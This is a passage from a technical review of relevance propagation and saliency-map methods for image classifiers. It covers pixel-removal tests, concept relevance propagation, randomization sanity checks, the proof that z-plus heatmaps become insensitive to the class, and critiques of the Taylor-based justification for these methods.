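This measure makes sense only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colors, and found that covering the object lowered the class logit more. They then compared heatmaps for 50,000 ImageNet images and about 15,000 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC, where an image can contain several labeled classes.

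The composites placed more relevance on the objects and distinguished better between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the z-plus rule highlighted much the same areas for both classes, a problem that later work studied in detail. Composites with the ε rule in the upper layers separated the two animals. Using the αβ rule in the upper layers lost this separation, but using it only in the lower layers kept the animals separate and reduced noise.

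A box score still cannot show which part of an object the network used, or whether it relied on the background in a particular image. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the experimenter plants the signal. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted patterns in graphs and trained classifiers to detect them. For three kinds of structured pattern, the classifiers were perfectly accurate, and the ε and γ rules put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the planted nodes. These rules consistently outperformed the αβ and z-plus rules, even though the models being explained were equally accurate.

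Every rule did poorly on a fourth kind of pattern, a sparse "needle". The top-ranked node belonged to the pattern only 27% to 33% of the time, although the classifier was about 80% accurate. So a rule that does well on broad patterns can still do poorly on small ones, and photographs may contain both.

### Removing the most relevant pixels first

Another test does not require anyone to know where the object is. If a heatmap ranks regions correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones first should make the class score fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a measure called the area over the perturbation curve:

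AOPC = (1/(L + 1))·Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k regions have gone, and the result is an average over many images. Suppose the score starts at 10 and two removals lower it to 7 and then 5. The drops are 0, 3 and 5, so the AOPC is 8/3, or about 2.67. If the less important region goes first and the scores are 10, 8 and 5, it is about 2.33.

They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. They divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel squares and replaced the 100 top-ranked squares, one after another, with random colors, which altered 15.7% of each image. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

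Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and with deconvolution, an earlier method that runs a network's filters backwards. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and the ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution came second. LRP's heatmaps also compressed to the smallest files, averaging 154 kilobytes on ImageNet, against 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity analysis. A smaller file suggests a simpler heatmap, but not necessarily a correct one. The experiment did not include the z-plus rule, so its results don't directly support using that rule throughout a deep network.

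A more general objection is that photographs with squares of random color look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network reacts unpredictably to the noise rather than because it has lost evidence for the class. Samek and colleagues chose random colors because they count a region as relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialized kind of removal. They also compared each heatmap with a random order of removal, which adds the same amount of noise. This control is useful, but it can't rule out that noise does more damage in some places than in others.

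One of their own results shows that unfamiliar images can affect the test. Sensitivity heatmaps for the classifier trained on MIT Places initially did clearly better than random order on MIT Places test images, but worse than random on SUN397. Samek and colleagues explain that SUN397 images lie outside the region of image space where the classifier learned to behave sensibly. If ordinary photographs from another dataset can have this effect, photographs full of colored squares probably can too. The test is still informative when one method wins by a wide margin on the same network, but it does not measure accuracy in absolute terms.

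### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap may show that a bird's head was relevant without showing whether the network used the color of its eye, the shape of its beak or something else. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022; journal version 2023) by combining relevance propagation with a variant of activation maximization.

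Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), restricts the backward pass to chosen units:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j)·m_j·R_j

where m_j is 1 for a chosen unit and 0 for every other unit in its layer. In practice, CRP can use whatever composite of rules the user prefers.

In the two-layer example with the z-plus rule, h1 has a relevance of 6 and h2 has 3. If only h1 passes relevance on, the heatmap is (6, 0). If only h2 does, it is (2, 1). They add up to the ordinary heatmap, (8, 1), which doesn't show that all of x2's relevance comes through h2.

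The backward pass can also start at a hidden unit's activation instead of at a class logit. The heatmap then shows what activates the unit, regardless of how later layers use it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies both versions to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. The map that starts at the output for a particular cell type shows which DNA letters affect that output through a given unit, while the map that starts at the unit shows what the unit detects in general.

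Achtibat and colleagues illustrate a unit with the dataset images in which it has the highest relevance, a method they call relevance maximization. They chose real images because user studies had found synthesized ones harder to interpret. Relevance and activation can differ because a later unit may not use a strong signal or may cancel it. For example, suppose a later unit computes max(0, x1 − x2). When x1 = 5 and x2 = 6, the output is zero, so x1 has no relevance. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, x1 has a relevance of 3 despite its smaller activation. In one layer of a ResNet, the correlation between the average activation and average relevance of a channel's neurons was 0.11. For a single strongly activated neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55.

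Ranking by relevance instead of activation can change what a unit seems to detect. For one channel of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, the most activating images showed brightly colored cars, bananas and artichokes, but the channel was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the most relevant image, an alligator, it ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the most activating image, an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%.

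In another case, two first-layer channels of a bird classifier both responded strongly to green, but relevance maximization suggested that one of them served to detect yellow. That channel's weights suppressed blue, the opposite of yellow, while the other channel's weights suppressed red. This supports the relevance-based reading without relying on anyone's impression of the images. Checking a reading against the weights is much harder in later layers.

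Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to investigate a photograph of a safe in which the heatmap highlighted a watermark. For one of the most relevant channels in the watermark region, the images that activated it most showed thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs, while the images in which it was most relevant mostly showed written characters. They then set the region's 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and found that the channels had helped the prediction but were not decisive. They also searched for other images in which one of these channels was relevant and found similar watermarks in several classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". That channel also helped the network recognize pumas by their whiskers, so deleting it might harm legitimate predictions.

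The intervention showed how much the network relied on the watermark, which relevance alone would not have shown. But it covered only one photograph, and the relevances depend on the propagation rules. If those rules incorrectly estimate how later layers use a unit, relevance maximization will select misleading images for that unit.

In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. They trained one network to use the border and another not to, and assigned 25 participants to each of five explanation methods. Participants who saw CRP heatmaps with example images recognized the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the next-best method, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer, the rates were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, which averages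 gradients over several steps, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance.

Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, even though it helped them most. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, and the least accurate. The participants already knew to look for the border, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. Finding an unknown fault from the same explanations could be much harder.

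## Heatmaps that ignore the predicted class (2018 to 2023)

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the z-plus rule to explain the classes "cat" and "dog" for a picture that contained both animals, and the rule highlighted much the same areas each time. A heatmap is class-insensitive if it stays the same when the user asks about a different class. The last layer separates the two logits, so a class-insensitive heatmap suggests that the method makes little use of the layers that decide the prediction.

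### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and made a new heatmap for the same image. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't help anyone find faults in the trained network, because an untrained network would produce nearly the same heatmap.

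In the main version of the test, they randomized the layers from last to first and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

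The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when layers were randomized, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its heatmaps did not change, partly because of a bug that kept them identical even after randomization had reached the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found the bug in *When Explanations Lie* (2020), but confirmed that randomizing the last layer leaves these heatmaps unchanged.

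With gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps, and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product. In a digit image with a background of zeros, gradient × input is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the heatmap. They report that the conclusions for images do not directly transfer to text.

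In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a digit, even though the network had learned no general connection between digits and labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. The two often looked very similar, and the edges often fell on the object that the classifier had named.

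### Why repeated sharing erases the class

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the z-plus rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and they also proved a theorem that explains its behavior.

One step of the z-plus rule is a matrix multiplication. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix Z is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i in the layer below. All shares are zero or positive, and each column sums to 1 because the rule redistributes all of a unit's relevance. The full backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one such matrix per layer.

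In the two-layer example network, let the units u1 = max(0, h1 + h2) and u2 = max(0, 2·h1 − h2) be the logits of two classes. At the input (2, 1), h1 passes all its relevance to x1, while h2 passes two thirds to x1 and one third to x2, so x2 can receive at most a third of the total, whatever happens in the layers above. The upper layer narrows this range further, so the choice of class can only move x2's share between zero and a sixth. The share is a sixth for u1, because h1 and h2 receive equal relevance, and zero for u2, because all the relevance goes to h1.

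More layers narrow the range again. Suppose every layer has two units and a matrix with the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the other starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Difference in first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
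| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) | 0.064 |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) | 0.010 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 40% of its previous size, and both vectors approach (2/3, 1/3). After five layers, the two opposite starting points produce almost the same heatmap.

The theorem covers the general case, where each layer has its own matrix. Let A1, A2, A3 and so on be non-negative matrices of limited size that approach a limit. No column of the limit may be zero, and no two of its columns may be orthogonal. Then the product of all the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

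A1·A2·A3·… = c·γᵀ

where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying any starting vector v by this matrix gives c·(γᵀv), which is the fixed vector c times a single number. Since users normally rescale a heatmap before they look at it, even that number disappears, except for its sign.

The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, which lie inside the cone that the old columns span. The largest angle therefore cannot grow. An appendix to *When Explanations Lie* shows that it shrinks to zero except in the excluded cases.

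Those exceptions matter for convolutional networks. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no positive entry in common, which happens when two units take input from entirely different units below. A 1 × 1 convolution never mixes positions in the image, so the heatmap converges separately at each position, and the layers above can still determine how much relevance each position gets. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters mix neighboring positions, but convergence across the whole image is slower than in fully connected layers.

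The theorem describes an infinite product, but real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. However, they treated every convolution as 1 × 1, which left out the slower mixing between positions.

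### Experiments on three networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested several methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They used 200 validation images and made three comparisons.

First, they measured the SSIM between the heatmaps for the correct class and a random other class. It was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example on VGG-16, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

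Second, they repeated the randomization test, starting from the last layer. The methods fell into the same two groups. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole z-plus heatmap, so they compared the original heatmap with both the new one and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity. The theorem predicts this flip, because the last layer can still change the single number that scales the whole heatmap.

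Third, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors and passed these down through the unchanged network. If unrelated vectors end up pointing in the same direction, the starting relevance no longer affects the result. They measured the alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, using five random vectors for each image. Every modified rule they tested except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. With the z-plus rule, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

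| Method | Does the relevance converge? |
|---|---|
| z-plus rule | Yes, among the fastest |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| αβ rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Basic LRP rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| DeepLIFT without mixing of signs | Yes, among the fastest |

The w-squared and bounded-input rules also produce only non-negative shares, so the theorem's argument extends to them. The αβ rule with β above zero has some negative entries, so the theorem does not cover it, but experiments found that it converges too. With α = 5, the rule loses less information about the upper layers of VGG-16, but its heatmaps are noisier.

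The basic rule avoids this convergence because it is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, and its matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT compares the activations for an image with those for a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each turn into the other at a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation because the experiment changed only the factor they consider decisive.

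They also consider why so few people had noticed the problem. Most ImageNet pictures contain one labeled object, so a heatmap that ignores the class usually still highlights the right object. When a heatmap does look wrong, users can easily blame the network. In some applications, the upper layers may matter little. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local signs of damage are informative by themselves, and there is no second object with competing evidence.

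### Contrastive and composite rules

Several researchers had noticed class-insensitive heatmaps and tried to correct them. In 2018, Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP, which computes one z-plus heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes. It rescales each heatmap to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive differences.

The subtraction removes what the heatmaps have in common, so the result depends on the class, but it can use only the differences that survived the backward pass. In the five-layer example, subtracting the second heatmap from the first leaves (0.010, −0.010), about 1% of the relevance that went in. Rescaling makes this remainder visible but does not recover the information that the intermediate layers averaged away. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP does not solve the underlying problem.

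Another contrastive method, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the rule only in the final fully connected layer. It applies the z-plus rule twice, once with the layer's weights and once with their signs reversed, and subtracts the second result from the first. This puts negative entries into that layer's matrix, and the heatmaps become more sensitive to the class. But they would converge again if there were more fully connected layers below it.

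*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the heatmaps of all classes, makes the classes compete for each feature, and sets irrelevant features to zero. With this change, gradient × input and LRP passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. As with contrastive LRP, comparing classes helps only as far as the original heatmaps differ, because very small differences would decide a competition between nearly identical heatmaps.

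Composites, which use the basic or ε rule near the output and a z-plus or αβ rule in the convolutional layers, go further because they let negative relevance through the layers where convergence is fastest. The example network shows both the gain and the limit:

| Rules | Heatmap for u1 | Heatmap for u2 |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus in both layers | (5, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Basic rule above, z-plus below | (5, 1) | (4, −1) |
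| Basic rule in both layers | (6, 0) | (6, −3) |

Near the input (2, 1), u2 equals 3·x1 − 3·x2, so raising x2 lowers the second class's score. The composite recovers the negative sign, which the z-plus rule loses. However, the composite's lower layer always divides the relevance of h2 between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1. The upper layer can scale both shares or reverse their signs, but it can't change that ratio.

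Sixt and colleagues found the same limit in VGG-16. When they randomized the upper layers, the composite heatmaps changed mostly in how strongly each region stood out, while the details within a region stayed the same. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf describe this as scaling a fixed heatmap on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can scale 64 regions. That is often enough to separate a cat from a dog on opposite sides of a picture, but it cannot show that one class depends on the shape of an ear and another on the texture of the fur next to it.

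Composites helped less with ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer and averages each channel over all positions just before it. In the backward pass, every position therefore receives the same gradient vector. The last convolutional maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole image, and the heatmaps still converge globally.

Sixt and Landgraf note that the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, who developed deep Taylor decomposition, had already addressed part of the problem. It recommends using few fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. Montavon and colleagues offered this as advice on designing networks, whereas the theorem shows that the rule is the cause.

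### Changing the question or the answer

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek gave the strongest experimental reply in 2022, when they tested heatmaps on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. A network might have to name the shape of one particular object among several. Because a program draws the scenes, the experimenters know exactly which pixels belong to that object. Sixt and Landgraf recount that the z-plus rule located these objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

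The results for the six-layer network already count against that suggestion. Sixt and Landgraf also repeated the CLEVR experiment with a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues reported. They compared each of 1,000 heatmaps for correct answers with two others, one for an incorrect answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and one for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

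Changing the question moved the heatmap to other objects, while changing the answer made no visible difference. Most pixels changed little in either comparison, but about ten times as many changed by the largest possible amount when the question changed as when the answer did.

The network's convolutional layers reduce the scene to an 8 × 8 grid of positions. The next layer receives every pair of positions, 4,096 in all, together with a numerical summary of the question. During training, this summary and the image features adapt to each other, so positions that match the question tend to produce higher activations. The z-plus rule therefore favors these positions whichever answer the user asks about. The question affects the heatmap through these forward-pass activations, which are computed below the layers that choose the answer.

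Both results can therefore be right. The heatmaps show which object the network attends to, which is what Arras and colleagues measured, but not why the network answered "cube".

The answer swap is a fairly mild test, though, because "cube" and "sphere" are rival answers about the same object, so even perfect heatmaps might highlight the same place for both. The two heatmaps should still differ in sign or in detail, since an edge that supports "cube" presumably counts against "sphere", but the z-plus rule cannot represent evidence against an answer. The experiment is more convincing alongside the ImageNet results, where the random class usually has nothing to do with the photograph.

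### Problems with the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six authors also wrote the deep Taylor paper, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

They began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how fast the class probability fell in three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the gradient methods scored better on the randomization test.

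One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmap patches A and B, it contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero. With variances of 0.1 and C = 0.001, the factor is about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy. In the 2023 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues add that anyone who tunes a method to do well on this test may end up choosing noisier heatmaps.

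Another cause is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves much of its behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on that grass, whatever the weights above them, so an accurate heatmap should be blank there before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate heatmap should have stayed similar too.

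They also proved that strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose that the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in another, and that all of them feed a unit with random weights. If the groups have equal numbers of activations and K is 10, the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. The heatmap of a randomized network should therefore still highlight many of the same regions. With K still at 10, the bound rises to 25% when there are a hundred weak activations for every strong one.

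These arguments undermine the use of SSIM scores to rank methods. A method that scores 0.3 does not necessarily give better explanations than one that scores 0.5. However, Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its predictions, and therefore the explanation. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation changes at all.

The patch-blurring result also does not show that a heatmap depends on the class. Guided backpropagation did well in that experiment, even though randomizing the last layer does not change its heatmaps. In a photograph with one main object, a method can find the pixels that matter to the prediction without using the layers that made it.

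### Revised tests and what they can detect

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question the choice of task. They built images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each heatmap should highlight. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original results depended partly on the data. But networks trained for different tasks can differ in every layer, so a heatmap that depends only on the lower layers could still pass this test.

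Hedström, Weber and colleagues developed two revised tests, which they presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the heatmaps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomizes the first layer first, so that strong features from trained lower layers do not survive. The other randomizes the whole network and measures the relative increase in the heatmap's entropy (how evenly its values spread over a set of ranges), instead of comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25.

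Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected the z-plus rule or guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The revisions also change what the test can detect. Heatmaps from the z-plus rule depend on the lower layers, so randomizing the first layer or the whole network can change them even if they ignore the layers near the output. The original order is a flawed way to compare methods, but it tests for the fault that Sixt and colleagues found.

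Comparing heatmaps for two classes is a simpler way to test whether a method ignores the predicted class. The image and the trained network stay the same, so the objections to randomized networks do not apply. Some similarity between the heatmaps is legitimate because the classes share the network's lower layers. Noise may also partly explain why gradient methods produce less similar heatmaps. But neither shared layers nor noise explains why the z-plus heatmaps for the correct class and a random class should be nearly identical. For those heatmaps to be accurate, almost every class would have to use the image's features in the same proportions, and the network could then hardly tell the classes apart.

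There is therefore a strong case against using the z-plus rule throughout a deep classifier to explain one class rather than another. The case against relevance propagation as a whole is much weaker, because the basic rule does not converge and composites keep coarse information about the class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from 2026, therefore makes a broad claim when it lists sanity-check failure as a common problem of methods that modify backpropagation.

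A z-plus heatmap may still show something other than the class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that heatmaps from modified backpropagation represent the input information that a network uses, rather than scoring each input's importance. This fits the CLEVR results, where the heatmap highlighted the object that the question was about. If so, the heatmap would also be of little help in understanding a network that uses the right part of the image but still gives the wrong answer.

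## Does Taylor's theorem justify the rules? (2017 to 2022)

The z-plus rule was derived from Taylor's theorem, yet in a deep classifier it produces nearly the same heatmap for every class. Either the derivation contains a mistake or it guarantees less than the rule's users assumed. Critics have examined the derivation by testing the rules on a linear model whose correct explanation they thought they knew, and by checking whether the method meets the theorem's conditions.

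### A signal and a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, begin with a linear model that has two inputs. The data mixes a signal y, which the model should recover, with a distractor ε, which has nothing to do with y:

x1 = y + ε

x2 = ε

The weights (1, −1) solve the task because x1 − x2 = y. By itself, x2 carries no information about y. Its weight is −1 only because subtracting x2 removes the distractor from x1.

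Suppose y is 1 and ε is 3, so the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. The basic LRP rule gives the heatmap (4, −3), so the second input receives relevance three times the size of the output even though it contains no signal. The distractor adds 3 to one relevance and −3 to the other. These amounts cancel in the forward pass but remain in the heatmap, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in such heatmaps to them. The w-squared rule gives (0.5, 0.5). Kindermans and colleagues consider (1, 0) correct, because they multiply each weight by the signal in its input.

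The z-plus rule gives (1, 0) here only by luck. Suppose the signal enters through the other input instead, with x1 = ε and x2 = ε − y. The same weights still recover y, and with ε = 4 and y = 1 the input is again (4, 3), but the right answer is now (0, 1). A rule that uses only the weights and activations must give the same heatmap in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the direction of the signal has to come from data.

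### Learning root points from data

In deep Taylor decomposition, choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor, because whatever remains of the input after subtracting the root point counts as signal. In the first case above, the right root point is (3, 3), which is the distractor alone. But the model's output is also zero at many other points, and Kindermans and colleagues note that this allows infinitely many rules.

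They narrow the choice with a further requirement: once the estimated signal is gone, the remainder should not help to predict y. The w-squared rule fails this test. It estimates the signal as (0.5·y, −0.5·y), which leaves ε + 0.5·y in both inputs. The requirement leads to a "pattern" for each unit:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Each entry of the pattern a measures how strongly one input varies with the unit's output across the dataset. If signal and distractor are independent, the pattern is (1, 0) in the first case and (0, −1) in the second. Multiplying by the weights and by y = 1 gives the heatmaps (1, 0) and (0, 1), as required.

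PatternAttribution runs ordinary backpropagation but replaces each weight with the weight times its pattern entry. For each ReLU unit, it learns two patterns, one from inputs that activate the unit and one from the rest, because the weights have to cancel the distractor only when the unit is active.

Kindermans and colleagues learned patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training images. They used 50,000 validation images to measure how much information about each unit's output was left in the remainder. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction removed little more of this information than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more. This suggests that the weights of real networks do a lot of canceling, as in the two-input example.

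They also replaced 9 × 9 pixel patches with their average color, starting with the most relevant patches. The two-pattern version made the class probability fall fastest, by a large margin. The version with one pattern per unit did worse than the basic LRP rule, even though, unlike the basic rule, it solves the linear example exactly. Solving a linear model correctly therefore does not reliably predict how well a rule works in a deep network. *When Explanations Lie* found that PatternAttribution also ignores the later layers, so learned root points do not fix class-insensitivity.

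The heatmap (1, 0) correctly shows where the data contains information about y, but it doesn't show how the model extracts that information. The weights show this, and they include x2: setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. PatternAttribution can also give different heatmaps for the same network and input, as in the two cases above, so its heatmaps partly describe the dataset.

### Root points and linear regions

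Kindermans and colleagues kept the Taylor framework and tried to choose better root points. In 2022, Sixt and Landgraf questioned the framework itself. They wrote the method in its most general form, in which the user supplies a function for each layer that picks a root point for any input, and the Taylor expansions determine the rest. They proved four propositions about this form, so that their results would not depend on any one rule.

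One proposition limits where root points may lie. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region. This limit still applies when the method expands one layer at a time, even though each layer is a much simpler function than the whole network, because at each layer the method expands the relevance from above as a function of the activations below. At the top, this relevance is the logit, so the root point must lie in the logit's linear region. One layer down, the function still contains all the corners of the layers above and adds those of its own layer. By induction, the permitted region at any layer is no larger than the linear region of the rest of the network.

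This undermines a main reason for the method. Montavon and colleagues had rejected a single expansion of the whole network partly because its nearest root often looks identical to the original image. If linear regions are tiny, valid root points for the separate layers must also be close to the input.

The proposition does require more than each separate expansion needs, at least in a one-layer network. In the example network, h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2). If negative inputs are allowed, the w-squared rule's root point for h2 at the input (1, 1.5) is (−0.25, 0.25). h1 is inactive there, so the root point lies outside the linear region of the output f = h1 + h2. But h2 is linear all the way from the input to the root point, so the expansion divides its activation of 2.5 exactly. Sixt and Landgraf themselves say that, in the one-layer case, any point where the unit stays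 active is a valid reference. The restriction matters more in deeper networks, because a unit's relevance also depends on the corners in the layers above it.

### Root points that stay fixed

Suppose that the root points do not move when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the heatmap is then

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f is the gradient of the logit and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The proof uses the product rule. At each layer, relevance is a slope multiplied by the distance from the activation to its root point. Within a linear region the slope is constant, and if the root point is fixed too, the distance grows exactly as fast as the activation. Each layer therefore passes down its ordinary derivative, and together these derivatives form the network's gradient.

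If x̃ is zero and R(0) is zero, the result is gradient × input. This is awkward because deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient. Sixt and Landgraf add that fixed root points would be a reasonable choice, since a user would have to search for them only once per linear region.

The term R(x̃) leaves more freedom than the comparison with gradient × input suggests. In the example network, the z-plus rule's root points at (2, 1) are (0.5, 1) for h1 and (0, 0) for h2. If they stay fixed as the input varies, h1 passes back 2·(x1 − 0.5) and −(x2 − 1), and h2 passes back x1 and x2. The heatmap is therefore

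(3·x1 − 1, 1)

while gradient × input gives (3·x1, 0). Both heatmaps change at the rate the gradient predicts, but they differ by a constant amount, which the first assigns to x2 and the second to x1. The proposition does not determine this constant.

### Root points that move with the input

In the z-plus rule, root points do move. For h1, the root point is (0.5, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (0.6, 1.2) at the input (2, 1.2). This movement affects the layers below. With only one activation a per layer, the slope that the next expansion uses is

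f′(a)·(1 − ã′(a))

multiplied by the slope from the layers above, where ã′(a) is the rate at which the root point moves as a changes. If the root point moves half as fast as the activation, the slope is halved. If it moves twice as fast, the slope changes sign.

Sixt and Landgraf generalize this formula to any number of units. Taylor's theorem restricts where a root point may lie but not how it moves, so a user can produce any slope. From this they infer that the method can justify any heatmap, and they call a theory that can justify anything "clearly insufficient."

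A single layer already allows a lot of freedom, even without any movement. At (2, 1), any point (s, 2·s) with s at or above zero is a permitted root point for h1. The only permitted one for h2 is (0, 0). Adding up the relevances gives the heatmap

(6 − 2·s, 2·s)

With s = 0 this is (6, 0), the same as gradient × input. With s = 0.5 it is (5, 1), the z-plus heatmap, and with s = 3 it is (0, 6). These heatmaps all sum to the output, and the expansions behind them are all exact.

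Extra requirements narrow the range. If no unit may pass back negative relevance, s must lie between 0.5 and 2, so x2 receives between 1 and 4. If the root point must also be the nearest permitted one, s must be 0.8, and the heatmap is (4.4, 1.6). Such requirements can therefore make the theory yield a single heatmap, and Montavon and colleagues had good reasons to prefer root points close to the input. But the z-plus rule does not always use the nearest root, and Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer that root.

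Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among contributors. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a set of four axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. Someone can still reject one of the axioms, but they are then disagreeing with a stated principle rather than a choice of root points.

### Smooth activation functions

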